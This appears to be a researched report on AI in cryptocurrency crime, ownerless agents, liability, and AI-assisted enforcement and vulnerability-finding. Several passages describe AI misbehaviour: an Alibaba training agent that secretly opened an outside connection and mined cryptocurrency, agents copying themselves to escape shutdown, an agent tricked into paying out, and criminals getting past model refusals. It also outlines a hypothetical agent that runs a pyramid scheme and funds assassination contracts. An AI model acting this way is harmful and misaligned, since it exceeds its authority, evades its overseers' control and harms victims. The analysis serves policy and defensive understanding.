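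Another criminal stole 26 gigabytes of data and tried to get between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it through ransom or sale. Anthropic did not report any payment for the data. One attacker claimed to have received $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies as rewards for reporting security flaws, while also extorting them.

Anthropic cautions that these cases aren't typical. Its broader study covers 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The most common activity was making attack tools such as malware, and 67.3% of the accounts were used for this, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). The study leaves out anyone Anthropic didn't catch, and those people may be more skilled.

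### Do scams that use AI make more money?

AI is probably more common in fraud than in any other crime. A romance or investment scam used to require a trained person to talk to each victim for weeks in the victim's language, which limited how many people a gang could deceive at once, as The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* explains. A language model can hold hundreds of these conversations, and face-swapping software lets the scammer join a video call as someone else.

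Chainalysis tried to measure the difference AI makes by comparing scams that had blockchain links to sellers of AI tools with scams that didn't. Scams with a link took in an average of $3.2 million each, compared with $719,000 for the others, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Impersonation Fraud Drives Record $17bn in Crypto Losses*. They also had about nine times as many transfers a day (35.1 against 3.89).

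This doesn't show that AI raised their income, because large scams may be more likely to buy AI tools. Suppose AI has no effect on income, and that out of 100 scams, ten large ones make $4 million each and 90 small ones make $600,000 each. If eight of the large scams and two of the small ones buy AI tools, the buyers will average about $3.3 million and the rest about $680,000, which is a wider gap than the one Chainalysis found.

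Scammers who use a free chatbot, or pay for one by card, leave no link on the blockchain, so Chainalysis would count them as not using AI. This creates a bias in the other direction. A better test would be to follow individual scams before and after their operators first bought AI tools, and compare them with similar scams whose operators never did.

AI may be helping scammers collect smaller sums from more people. If both kinds of scam lasted equally long, those linked to AI sellers made only about half as much per transfer as the others, although not every transfer is a payment from a victim.

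TRM Labs' *The 2026 AI-in-Crime Adoption Index* (2026) scores four kinds of cryptocurrency crime from 0 to 100 based on how common AI is, how many stages of the crime it appears in, and how advanced it is. The overall score rose from about 28 in 2024 to 54 in 2026. Scams scored highest and drug dealing lowest. Darknet drug buyers have warned one another about markets that look AI-generated and complained about a seller whose AI-made product photos didn't match the drugs.

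The index measures adoption, not harm or profit. Where TRM can't measure AI use directly, its experts estimate it. A capability counts from the year somebody first documents it, so more research and news coverage can raise the score even if criminals' behaviour stays the same. TRM sells investigation software, which gives it a commercial interest in the subject.

Some of the figures published with the index are even less reliable. Reported losses to AI scams rose about 400-fold between the first and second quarters of 2026, but TRM warns that one very large report caused much of the increase. Reports of scams involving AI have increased about 13-fold since 2022, which may partly be because victims have become better at recognising AI, though TRM thinks many still miss it.

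### More attacks, but how much more money?

| Crime | Change in volume | Change in income |
|---|---|---|
| Ransomware, 2025 | Victims named on leak sites up 50% | Down about 8%, or roughly level after expected revisions |
| Cryptocurrency hacks, first half of 2026 | Up from 83 to 201 | No sign of a rise outside North Korea |
| Romance and investment scams known as "pig butchering" | Number of separate scams up 164% in a year | Losses reported to the FBI up 24% in 2025 |

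In all three cases, volume grew much faster than income. AI may have contributed to the extra attacks, but TRM Labs agrees that it hasn't yet changed the economics of ransomware.

The number of hacks can be a misleading guide to how much thieves take. TRM attributes about $600 million, or 61% of what hackers stole in the first half of 2026, to North Korea. That leaves roughly $380 million for everyone else, compared with about $700 million per half-year in 2025 by Chainalysis's count. The two companies count differently, so private thieves' income may not have fallen, but it didn't double as the number of hacks did. About eight hacks, 4% of the total, accounted for 75% of the losses.

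Fraud is the type of crime most likely to have brought in more money. Investment Executive reported that Chainalysis had counted at least $14 billion in cryptocurrency scams for 2025 and expected its usual revisions to raise the total above $17 billion. Chainalysis first put the 2024 total at $9.9 billion and later raised it to $12 billion. The increase from 2024 to 2025 is about 40%, whether we compare the first estimates or the revised 2024 total with the projected 2025 total.

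It is unclear how much of this is due to AI. *Mass texts and EZ-Pass phishing* (Garcia, 2026) describes a largely Chinese criminal network that sends Americans fake demands for unpaid road tolls. Sending the same text message to millions of people doesn't require an AI agent. TRM's total for scams in 2025 is $35 billion, twice Chainalysis's, so the two companies' totals differ by more than the year's growth.

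The FBI's figures come from victims' complaints, so they don't depend on how either company labels addresses. Reported losses from pig butchering, in which a scammer gains somebody's trust and then steers them into a fake investment, rose from $5.8 billion in 2024 to $7.2 billion in 2025. That is growth of about a quarter, down from about half in each of the previous two years. If AI were the main cause, growth would probably have sped up as the tools improved. AI may still have kept losses rising when they would otherwise have levelled off.

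### Doing without accomplices

Agents may help offenders more by replacing accomplices than by raising income. Police often solve cases because somebody in the group informs on the others, falls out with them or makes a mistake. Suppose each member of a gang of ten independently has a 5% chance per year of exposing it. The gang then has a 40% chance of exposure each year. If agents replace eight of the members, the chance drops to about 10%.

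Replacing accomplices with AI agents reduces the chance of punishment, *p* in Becker's formula, partly because an undercover officer can't infiltrate a group by applying for a job that an agent does. It also leaves fewer people to share the money, so a crime that wasn't worth it for ten people may be worth it for two.

The effect could be largest in the scam compounds of Southeast Asia, which still rely on trafficked workers to talk to victims. TRM expects AI could displace some of that labour. Fewer people would then suffer in the compounds, but the police would also hear from fewer escaped workers about where the compounds are and who runs them.

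However, using agents also creates new ways to get caught. An offender who rents a model from a company leaves records there, and Anthropic found the extortionist among its own users. Stolen keys can hide who is responsible, because the activity appears to come from the key's owner. An agent's code may also contain clues. JadePuffer's code was full of notes about what it was doing and why, which Clark thinks could help defenders recognise such attacks.

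People working alone still make mistakes. A French-speaking ShinyHunters affiliate accidentally exposed the address of one of his own servers and the access codes for several of his Telegram bots. Someone working alone may have no colleague to notice an error like that before the police do.

However, according to Anthropic, investigators can no longer reliably infer from an attack's sophistication that a government or a large gang was behind it. In the spring of 2026, a single French-speaking activist used Claude to break into websites connected with European political parties and took about 140,000 records, some of which listed people's political opinions.

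### Small victims

Cheap labour also makes small victims worth attacking. Suppose one small organisation in 50 pays a $5,000 ransom, so each attack brings in $100 on average. A criminal who spends a day on each attack, and could earn $300 a day doing something else, loses $200 every time. If an agent can do the job for $10, each attack makes $90. (These numbers are illustrative.)

The PaperCut campaign fits this pattern. As GreyNoise points out, the high share of schools probably reflects who buys the program. The attacker didn't have to decide whether a particular school was worth a day's work.

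Small crimes are harder to police, because tracing a $5,000 ransom across borders can cost more than the ransom. Victims in 48 countries also report to 48 police forces, if they report at all, and it may be that none of them realises how large the campaign is. But if the police connect the cases, arresting one person could stop hundreds of attacks, far more than arresting one affiliate of a large ransomware gang does.

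### Getting paid and staying free

An agent helps its owner most with avoiding identification. It does little once the police have identified the owner, because it doesn't give the owner a safe place to live.

Agents also haven't solved the problem of turning stolen cryptocurrency into spendable money. TRM hasn't seen AI used to move ransom payments between wallets or blockchains, probably because ordinary software already does this well. The difficulty is cashing out through an exchange. Criminals can buy AI-made documents and face-swapping software to pass an exchange's identity checks, and one seller charged about $500 for a fake face. These tools may let them open an account under a false name, but the exchange can still trace where the deposits came from and freeze them.

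## What changes when an AI agent holds its own cryptocurrency?

Criminals who use AI agents usually mean to collect the money themselves, but an agent can also hold it. Banks open accounts only for people and organisations whose identity they have checked, but a program can generate its own cryptocurrency keys in a fraction of a second and start receiving payments. If it can also pay its own bills, it might keep running after its owner loses interest, dies or goes to prison, leaving the police with nobody to arrest.

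Some agents already have wallets. Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a social media account, promoted a joke token called GOAT until the tokens in its wallet were worth more than $1 million. Marino and Juels describe another agent, Lobstar Wilde, that tried to tip somebody $100 and accidentally sent tokens worth $450,000. An attacker tricked a third agent, AIXBT, into handing over about $100,000 in ether.

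### The pyramid scheme

Marino and Juels argue that four properties of blockchains let agents with cryptocurrency do kinds of harm that agents with ordinary money can't. In general, nobody can block a payment (sovereignty), and nobody can reverse one or change a smart contract (immutability). Addresses don't carry names (pseudonymity), and smart contracts let strangers do business without trusting each other (trustless transactions).

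In the paper's main example, an owner tells an agent to increase its cryptocurrency however it sees fit. The agent uses a smart contract to launch a pyramid scheme, which pays early investors with later investors' money.

Sovereignty and immutability lead to a harm that Marino and Juels call autonomy. Nobody can remove the contract, so the agent can keep collecting money from it and spend that money on other schemes. Even if somebody switches the agent off, the contract can go on attracting victims.

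Because cryptocurrency accounts are pseudonymous, investigators may be unable to link the contract to the agent, and so unable to stop it from launching another. They may not realise that an agent wrote the contract, which would make it hard to know how common such schemes are.

Trustless transactions let the agent guarantee that the helpers it recruits will be paid automatically. In the example, it bets the scheme's proceeds on the deaths of politicians and then publishes a second contract offering a reward for killing them. The killer wouldn't have to trust the agent, or even know that it was an AI, and the offer could outlast the agent.

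Marino and Juels concede that some objections to this are reasonable. Exchanges can identify people, stablecoin issuers can freeze tokens, the public transaction record helps investigators, and Ethereum's users once agreed to undo a theft. They accept that these checks make the harms milder, and most of their proposed defences depend on these checks. They also accept that better safety training may reduce the risk from faulty or misused agents.

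Another objection is that people already commit these crimes with cryptocurrency. One reply is that agents can work at a far greater scale than people, make mistakes, and seek money as a step towards some other goal. Those are good reasons to expect more such crimes, but weaker reasons to call them a new kind. People have run pyramid schemes on smart contracts for years. In 2022 American regulators charged 11 people over Forsage, a scheme that had taken more than $300 million. The regulators couldn't delete its contracts, but they could identify founders and promoters. An agent would make the most difference if there were no such people to find.

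Marino and Juels suggest testing agents before release, limiting what they can spend, requiring a person's signature on some payments and building kill switches into the contracts the agents write. A company worried about its own agent might do all of this, but a criminal would leave most of it out.

### Contracts that pay for crimes

The reward for killing politicians is a version of an older idea. In 2016 Ari Juels, Ahmed Kosba and Elaine Shi described criminal smart contracts, which would hold a reward and pay it to whoever committed a particular crime. Somebody who hires a criminal normally risks paying for nothing, and the criminal risks not getting paid. The contract would protect both.

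But a smart contract has no direct access to information about events outside the blockchain. Allen and colleagues explain one solution using a reward for vandalising the Washington Monument. Before the crime, the vandal records a distinctive detail, such as a red balloon, in sealed form. Afterwards, the vandal unseals it, and the contract checks whether news reports mention a red balloon. A language model can easily interpret the reports, which would be hard for a simple program, so AI removes one of the obstacles.

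The contract still needs an oracle, a service that brings outside information onto the blockchain. The oracle's operator can refuse requests that look criminal. But a request can look harmless, such as asking whether an article mentions a red balloon, so the operator may also have to examine the contract. Criminals could set up their own oracle, but then everyone using it would have to trust whoever ran it. The police can also see a public offer, so they can guard the target and trace the reward.

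Allen and colleagues still class these contracts as a future risk, ten years after the idea appeared. This suggests that a guaranteed anonymous payment is not enough to create a market for violence. Crimes that produce digital files, such as stealing company documents, may suit the contracts better because software can check the files directly. Juels helped write or edit all three works, so they aren't independent. He is also chief scientist at Chainlink Labs, which develops oracles.

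### How many agents really trade on their own?

In *Paper Agents, Paper Gains*, Yu, Zhao and Sui (2026) examined agents that supposedly invest cryptocurrency. They found that 1,035 of 1,900 projects labelled as AI offered trading or investment, and they closely studied ten of the more prominent ones. Only three of the ten actively traded pooled money. The others gave advice, ran simulations or made passive investments.

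Four of the ten had public wallet addresses, but the researchers couldn't tell whether software or a person had started the trades, because a blockchain shows which key signed a payment but not who decided to make it. The team behind ElizaOS, a popular toolkit for building agents, told the researchers that language models "cannot trade well" without human insight. The team behind Virtuals, another platform, said few of its agents could do advanced trading.

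The ten projects weren't a random sample, and the survey ended in November 2025. Two of the researchers work for Pantera Capital, which invests in cryptocurrency, and the third works for Ava Labs, a blockchain company. They had little reason to make the industry look bad, which makes their finding more believable.

The agents also attracted far more money than they seem to have earned. Yu and colleagues found that 925,323 wallets holding tokens linked to 11 agent projects had lost a combined $191.7 million by early 2026, while the projects' own investments were up $34.3 million. Eliza, the largest agent, managed about $23 million at its peak but only $139,000 by the end of November 2025. An agent that raises money by selling a popular token may run short when demand for the token falls.

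Better evidence of agents trading real money has appeared since then. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) reports on 3,505 agents that traded their users' ether for 21 days in February and March 2026, in a market of 12 joke tokens. But people supplied the money, and one platform ran all the agents, so it could presumably have switched them off.

### What it would take to be unstoppable

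Allen and colleagues think the industry confuses automation with autonomy. A wallet automates payments, letting an agent make them without asking anybody, but an ordinary bank's software can do that too. The wallet doesn't make the agent more intelligent or harder to shut down, and whoever runs the agent's server can still turn it off.

They do worry about agents that nobody could shut down, which they call unstoppable autonomous agents. Somebody might build one deliberately, or an agent built for other work might escape and copy itself. In one study they cite, models copied themselves on the same machine. In another, models could rent servers and write self-spreading programs but couldn't complete the whole process of copying themselves elsewhere, and identity checks were a particular obstacle. Agents have improved a lot since those tests, so the technical steps are probably easier now.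 But server companies decide what identity checks to require, and better software doesn't automatically defeat them.

Qu, Zhao and colleagues describe four levels of independence for AI agents in *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026). At the first, a person pays for everything the agent uses. At the second, the agent earns enough to cover its own costs, but shutting down its server still stops it. At the third, it starts copies elsewhere faster than others can shut them down. At the fourth, it can also rewrite its own methods when conditions change. They concluded in April 2026 that no agent had fully reached the fourth level.

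The second level requires expected income to cover the cost of the model, servers, tools, transaction fees and failed attempts. Qu and colleagues cite a developer whose agent published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, and a model that costs about a dollar an hour to run, or $168 a week. An agent with that income and that model cost would have about $32 a week left to pay for everything else. Agents in 2025 did badly at larger jobs, completing 2.5% of the freelance projects in one test, but that figure is probably well out of date.

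Profit also limits how fast an agent can copy itself. Suppose each copy makes $32 a week and setting up a new one costs a hypothetical $100. Ten copies would then make enough each week to add about three more, so the group would shrink if companies shut down four a week and grow if they shut down two. A state could therefore shrink the group without finding every copy. Freezing some of the money would also help by leaving the agent less to spend on replacements.

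Spore.fun, an experiment launched in 2024, is an early attempt to build AI agents that hold their own cryptocurrency. Its agents issue tokens to pay their costs and create successors. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) explains that agents like these can generate keys inside secure hardware that hides them even from the person who started the agent. A court could jail that person and still not get the money, though the hardware's owner could still unplug the machine.

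### Whom would a court punish?

*Operational Agency* (2026) explains that under current law AI is property and has no legal duties. A court can't convict an agent, and deleting one wouldn't frighten other offenders the way jailing a person might. An agent told to maximise its income might consider the risk of confiscation, but prison adds nothing to *f*, the severity of punishment in Becker's model. Deterrence therefore still depends mostly on finding a person or company to punish.

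Holding someone responsible for an AI agent's crime is fairly straightforward when a company openly runs the agent, because the company can be held responsible under existing rules, according to *Where AI meets blockchain* (Wu, 2026). It is harder if the owner didn't intend the crime, and harder still if nobody knows who the owner is.

Researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba ran into the problem of intent while training an agent called ROME. A firewall reported suspicious traffic from their servers. They first suspected a configuration mistake or an outside attacker, according to *Let It Flow* (2025), their account of the project. But the alerts kept returning, at times when the agent was running code. It had opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and used the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency. Nobody had asked it to do either, and its tasks didn't require it. The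 researchers think the behaviour was a side effect of training that rewarded the agent for succeeding at tasks.

The agent mined on Alibaba's own computers, so there was little for a court to do. If it had mined on a customer's computers, the customer could probably have sued Alibaba for the cost, perhaps by showing that the company had been careless. A criminal conviction would have been harder, because many offences require intent or at least recklessness, and the researchers had not expected the agent to do anything like this.

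*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) calls this a responsibility gap and proposes strict liability (guilt without proof of intent) for users who take risks that are common knowledge. Knowingly bypassing an agent's safeguards would be a separate offence, and developers would be liable for harm to the public. Under such rules, each publicised accident would narrow the gap by making the risk more widely known. For example, developers who have read about ROME will find it hard to claim that an agent's mining was unforeseeable.

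Strict liability doesn't help if the police can't identify the owner. One alternative in *The Agent Economy* (2026) is to make agents post a deposit that pays for any harm they cause. If an agent has a 50% chance of losing a $10,000 deposit, the expected penalty is $5,000, so a crime that would otherwise net more than that is still profitable on average. Larger deposits would deter more crimes but also shut out many harmless agents.

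*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) suggests that the law could treat an ownerless agent as a legal person, so that a court has somebody to hold accountable. Qu and colleagues warn that owners could avoid liability by letting an agent with legal personhood and an almost empty wallet take the blame. They would rather let courts freeze or seize the agent's funds and also pursue anyone who helped launch it or profited from it.

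*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes assigning responsibility according to who holds the keys that authorise an action. This would work for many businesses, but not if the only copy of the keys is sealed inside a machine. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a register that excludes agents without a clear owner. An agent separated from its owner would lose its authority when its credentials expired, but it could still deal with businesses that don't check the register.

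The money an owner takes from an agent may often be investigators' best lead. Qu and colleagues expect developers to prefer agents that share a wallet with them or send them part of the profit. Investigators can trace those payments to an exchange, as they do with other criminals. An owner who takes nothing is much harder to find but also has less reason to launch the agent. Some would still launch one as an experiment, for a cause or out of malice.

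### What an ownerless agent still needs

| Need | Where the agent gets it | What a state can do |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Cloud companies or networks of privately owned machines | Order companies to shut down servers; scattered machines take longer to find |
| A model | An AI company, a reseller or a downloaded copy | Order a company to cut off access; downloaded copies are out of reach |
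| Money | Customers, token buyers or victims | Ask issuers to freeze stablecoins; nobody can freeze bitcoin or ether |
| Online accounts | Websites and payment services | Require identity checks and have accounts closed |
| Goods and physical work | Shops, couriers and hired people | Question or arrest people, inspect parcels and send undercover officers |

Computing power is probably the most useful of these to the police, because an agent stops without it. Networks that rent out private machines offer an alternative to big cloud companies, but they are small. Wu found that one of them, io.net, listed 327,000 devices but had only about 2,000 to 7,000 active on a typical day. That is still more than enough to run a few agents. Such networks can also handle large computing jobs, since more than 70 independent operators jointly trained a fairly large language model in early 2026.

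An agent that rents its model depends on a company that can cut it off. Running a downloaded model avoids that dependence but requires the agent to have more computing power of its own, and powerful processors are harder to hide than a file.

A state's power over an agent's money also depends on which currency the agent holds. Wu describes an experiment in which the Bitcoin Policy Institute, an advocacy group, gave 36 models 9,000 hypothetical decisions about money. The models chose stablecoins for 53% of payments but bitcoin for 79% of long-term savings. If real agents did the same, states could often interrupt their spending but not seize their savings. The models were only answering questions, though, and an agent trying to avoid the police might choose differently.

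Agents can also hire people. On the website RentAHuman, one agent advertised for somebody to bring its owner a cold Pepsi at a club in Barcelona. Krook worries that an agent could divide a crime into errands so small that nobody hired for them would realise they were part of it. The law would generally treat these people as innocent, so the threat of punishment wouldn't deter them. But they would also have less reason to hide what they did from the police, and could hand over messages, payment records and delivery addresses even if they didn't know who or what had hired them.

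A state can use most of these points of control only in its own territory or with foreign help. An agent on servers in a country that ignores foreign court orders could keep running, but like Russian ransomware gangs, it would depend on that country's government to tolerate it.

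## What does AI give to police, regulators and defenders?

Police and security staff can use AI agents as easily as offenders can. An investigator can have one read years of payment records overnight, and a software company can have one look for flaws before a thief finds them. Governments also gain a new intermediary to pressure, because the companies that rent out AI models can see much of what their customers do with them.

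### Reading the blockchain by machine

An analyst can follow one theft by hand but can't read every payment on a blockchain. Machine learning helps because laundering often follows a recognisable pattern. In a peel chain, for example, a large sum passes through dozens of new addresses, and at each step a small part splits off towards an exchange. The software represents payments as a graph, where each transaction is a point with arrows to the transactions that spend its money. Analysts label some transactions as criminal or legitimate, and the software learns from these examples which combinations of amounts, fees and neighbouring payments tend to accompany crime. It then scores the unlabelled transactions.

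In a well-known 2019 study, Mark Weber and colleagues at MIT, IBM and the tracing company Elliptic tested how well machine learning detects illicit bitcoin transactions. They used 203,769 transactions, of which Elliptic had labelled 2% as illicit and 21% as legitimate. They trained several models on the earlier transactions and tested them on the later ones. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, found 67% of the illicit transactions, and about 96% of those it flagged were illicit. A neural network designed for graphs found 51%, and 81% of those it flagged were illicit.

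For the random forest, that works out to about 33 false alarms among 15,587 legitimate transactions, or 0.2%. But about one in 15 of the labelled transactions in the test was illicit, and crime is probably much rarer across the whole blockchain. If 1,000 of a million transactions were illicit, the same model would catch 670 of them and wrongly flag about 2,100 others, so about three-quarters of the transactions it flagged would be legitimate.

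Elliptic supplied the labels, so the test measured how well the models reproduced the company's judgements. The models also did badly after a darknet market closed during the test period, and retraining the random forest after every period didn't fix this. Police who close a market may therefore make the models that helped them watch it less accurate, at least until analysts have labelled enough of what the sellers do next.

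In a 2024 trial closer to police work, researchers at Elliptic, MIT and IBM trained a model to recognise whole chains of payments, and gave an exchange 52 suspicious chains that ended in its customers' accounts. The exchange had already linked 14 of them (27%) to money laundering, far above the normal rate for its customers. The other 38 could be mistakes or laundering the exchange had missed. A rate of one good lead in four is excellent for an investigator deciding whom to look at first, but far too low to justify freezing accounts automatically.

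Tracing companies also sell tools for officers who have never studied a blockchain. With Chainalysis's Rapid, launched in 2025, an officer enters an address and gets a plain-language summary of its history and suggestions for where to look next. TRM Labs says its AI tools and blockchain data helped map the money behind EvilTokens, a criminal service that Microsoft shut down in September 2026. Both accounts come from the companies selling the tools, and no independent trial seems to have checked how often such summaries mislead officers who don't know enough to spot a mistake.

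Results from public bodies are somewhat better evidence. Avon and Somerset Police in England tried an AI tool called Söze, which reportedly went through the evidence in 27 complex cases in 30 hours. An estimate given at the time was that this might have taken a person 81 years, but the time saved isn't very informative without an error rate. The US Treasury credited machine learning with recovering $1 billion from check fraud in the year to September 2024. The Treasury was judging its own work, and it already had the records it needed because it had issued the checks.

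### What stays slow

Tracing takes up a small part of the time in most cases. American agents arrested Roman Sterlingov in April 2021, a jury convicted him of running Bitcoin Fog almost three years later, and his appeal lasted into 2026. Faster tracing software would have done little to speed up the verdict.

An officer still needs a subpoena or a warrant to learn who owns an exchange account, and getting evidence from abroad takes longer. A review group appointed by President Obama found in 2013 that foreign requests for American records took about ten months on average. Governments can shorten the wait by agreement. Since 2022 British authorities have been able to order data directly from American companies, and they sent more than 20,000 such orders in the first two years. But the two governments had to trust each other first, and software cannot make the Russian government answer a request.

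If tracing takes 30 days, obtaining foreign records 300 and the prosecution 900, then cutting the tracing to three days shortens the case by about 2%. The saving in labour is much bigger, because the same analyst can trace ten times as many cases. But a longer list of suspects produces few extra convictions without more detectives and courts. Norway's tax administration already had the names of 64,381 people who hadn't declared their cryptocurrency, and it did not pursue most of them.

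Speed matters more when the target is money, because stolen coins can reach an exchange within hours and a freeze doesn't have to wait for a trial. According to Chainalysis, companies had frozen 44% of the $6.4 billion stolen from Binance in October 2026 by the day after the theft. They could do this partly because some of the money was in stablecoins, but faster tracing should also help in thefts like this, even if nobody arrests the thief.

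### Finding the flaws first

Better software protects people even from criminals whom no court can reach. A ransomware gang in Russia loses income whenever its way into a network stops working, even if nobody has identified its members. In Becker's terms, the offender's cost *c* rises and the expected gain *g* falls, while the chance of punishment stays the same.

AI has become very good at finding software flaws. On CyberGym, an academic test, language models went from finding under 20% of the flaws at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which lets selected companies and open-source projects use its Mythos model to search important software for flaws. Anthropic also scans open-source programs itself and reports what it finds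 to their maintainers. By November 2, these scans had found 37,966 candidate flaws.

Far fewer flaws have been through the whole process. The table compares the figures Coopersmith (2026) quoted in May, in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, with those Anthropic (2026) published in November.

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
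| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

The security company VulnCheck gives a gloomier count. Its researcher Patrick Garrity counted 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more reported to maintainers, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). About 4% of these had been fixed. Between early September and early November, Anthropic added 11,813 findings and marked only 15 more as fixed, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

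The two counts measure different things. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, explains that the 629 includes every flaw for which a maintainer published a fix after receiving the report, even if the maintainer never replied. Neither count includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. The true number of repairs is probably higher than either count, but outsiders can't tell by how much. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, which may explain its harsher tone.

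Human review is the bottleneck. By October Anthropic had found over 29,000 possible security flaws but had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand. It sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for everything, and those maintainers, many of them volunteers, now have to check them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices, published 34 Anthropic reports on it. He rejected 19 as not being security flaws and rated six as minor, and nine were still awaiting a decision.

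This seems inconsistent with Anthropic's figure that 94.2% of reviewed findings are genuine. That rate covers only the 6,376 findings that outside security firms checked, about 17% of the total. KIberblick adds that Anthropic counts duplicates as genuine, along with flaws that maintainers decline to fix. In one comparison of severity ratings that VulnCheck cites, Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, while the maintainers gave 51.3% of them those ratings.

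AI could also write the repairs, but it has been less reliable at this. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two leading models to patch six serious and complicated flaws under a range of conditions. The models rarely blocked every known attack route without changing how the program behaved. They often blocked some routes and missed others, or added code that passed the tests without fixing the cause. A bad patch is worse than none if the owner assumes the flaw is fixed. The sample was small and unusually hard, however, and newer models have come out since.

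A patch protects only those who install it, and it shows attackers where the flaw was. Infosecurity Magazine reported in October 2026 that, according to Moody's, organisations typically take three months to patch flaws that attackers exploit.

The share of recorded security flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, according to a VulnCheck finding that the French technology site Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. The number of recorded flaws had passed 100,000 by mid-November 2026, more than twice the total for 2025, and VulnCheck credits AI with most of the increase. At a steady share, the number of exploited flaws also doubled, from roughly 700 to 1,400. That count is a poor measure of harm, since attackers may use one flaw against a single company and another against thousands.

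VulnCheck knew of only two flaws that attackers had exploited among the 442 that Anthropic is credited with finding, or about 0.5%. At the general rate, there would have been six. Maintainers may have fixed these flaws before anyone could exploit them, or the flaws may have been of little use to a thief. With numbers this small, the difference could also be due to chance.

### Companies that can cut off a criminal

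When somebody rents a model over the internet, the company that runs it can look for signs of crime, close the account and tell the police. The company can also decide who gets its strongest models. Anthropic now offers its bug-finding models through three tiers of access, according to Todd in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. Giving defenders access before the public lets them start repairs while most attackers are still using weaker tools.

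Microsoft's action against EvilTokens shows how this kind of control works alongside older ones. EvilTokens, sold on Telegram, was a kit for taking over email accounts. Its customers sent people a short code and asked them to type it into a real Microsoft page, as people do when connecting a printer or smart TV. Entering the code approved the criminal's session, which let the criminal read the victim's email without a password, sometimes even after the victim had changed the password. An AI assistant then searched the inbox, identified who could authorise payments and drafted messages impersonating people they trusted. The assistant cut this work from days or weeks to minutes, Microsoft told Greig (2026) for *Two arrested in UK after Microsoft takedown of ‘Eviltokens’ AI-chatbot for cybercriminals*.

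Microsoft linked the service to more than 12,000 inboxes at over 10,000 organisations. The service's operators collected about $1.1 million in cryptocurrency from more than 700 addresses, according to *Microsoft and Coinbase probe leads to arrest of crooks behind 'EvilTokens'* (Roberts, 2026). That averages about $1,570 per address, so the money was probably customers' fees, and the customers may have stolen far more. Greig reports a price of $1,500 to join and $500 a month, but Roberts reports $100 to $300 a month.

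Microsoft and Health-ISAC, a nonprofit that works on health care security, sued in an American court. With the court's permission, Microsoft seized 50 websites and disabled at least 150 other web domains. Coinbase shared intelligence with Microsoft for months, and Microsoft called OpenAI an important partner. In September, London police arrested two men on suspicion of fraud and money laundering, then released them on bail while the investigation continued.

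EvilTokens' operators depended on hosting companies, cloud services and several AI models, and investigators could pressure the provider of each. The two suspects also lived in a country whose police were willing to arrest them. It is unclear how much the AI companies' help mattered, because Microsoft wouldn't name the other models involved, and a service that can switch between models can keep running after losing one. Finding software flaws wouldn't have stopped EvilTokens, because it abused a sign-in feature that worked as designed.

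Safeguards built into AI models are weaker than the power to close accounts. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, found that criminals mostly got help from AI models by claiming to have permission. Allen and colleagues expect built-in safeguards to prove inadequate as agents gain access to more systems, and recommend controls on what an agent's environment allows it to do.

### Models that nobody can recall

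A company can ban only the customers it serves. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make a model work, for anybody to download. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machine or a rented one. The developer then can't see what the model is doing, close an account or take the weights back, and users can retrain the model to stop it refusing anything. Cisco Talos watched one offender switch from a model that refused a task to an uncensored one that did it.

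Much of the criminal AI market still depends on suppliers that could cut it off. Rapid7, another security company, found that few criminal AI services seem to have built their own models. Most repackage commercial models or adapt downloadable ones. A commercial supplier can block a reseller once it notices the pattern of use, but nobody can block a downloaded copy.

Withholding a strong model therefore mostly gives defenders time. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the best downloadable models trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. If that still holds, defenders have about as long as organisations typically take to install a patch for an exploited flaw, with no time left to find the flaw and write the patch. A government could forbid its companies to publish powerful models, but it would need other countries to do the same, and it couldn't recall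 the copies people already have.

### Could the state become too powerful?

All of this assumes that enforcers deserve help. Civil libertarians worry more about what else enforcers could do with the tools. For most of history, police couldn't watch everybody, mainly because it would have taken too many officers. In 2014 Kevin Bankston and Ashkan Soltani estimated that following a suspect in cars cost about $275 an hour, while tracking the suspect for a day cost about $10 an hour with a GPS device and about $5 an hour through a phone. They argued that when surveillance gets this much cheaper, people lose a protection that its high cost had given them without any law.

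Financial records had the same protection. American banks and other businesses filed about 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity in the 2023 fiscal year. A 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for banks, found that investigators followed up on only about 4% of its members' reports. Reading every report would have taken a very large number of analysts, but AI agents might be able to do it on a modest computing budget.

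Blockchains make the problem worse because their records are public and permanent. A government that learns who owns an address can see every payment that address has made, including those that were legal at the time. From 2027, tax offices in dozens of countries will start sharing the reports that exchanges file on their customers. If a government combined these reports with address clustering and AI companies' records of what people ask their models, it could keep a financial file on almost every user at very little cost per person. It could use these files to find fraud rings, but also to find everybody who had given money to its opponents. On this view, the state's enforcement advantage is far more likely to grow too large than to erode, and the small groups most at risk are dissidents, journalists and unpopular minorities.

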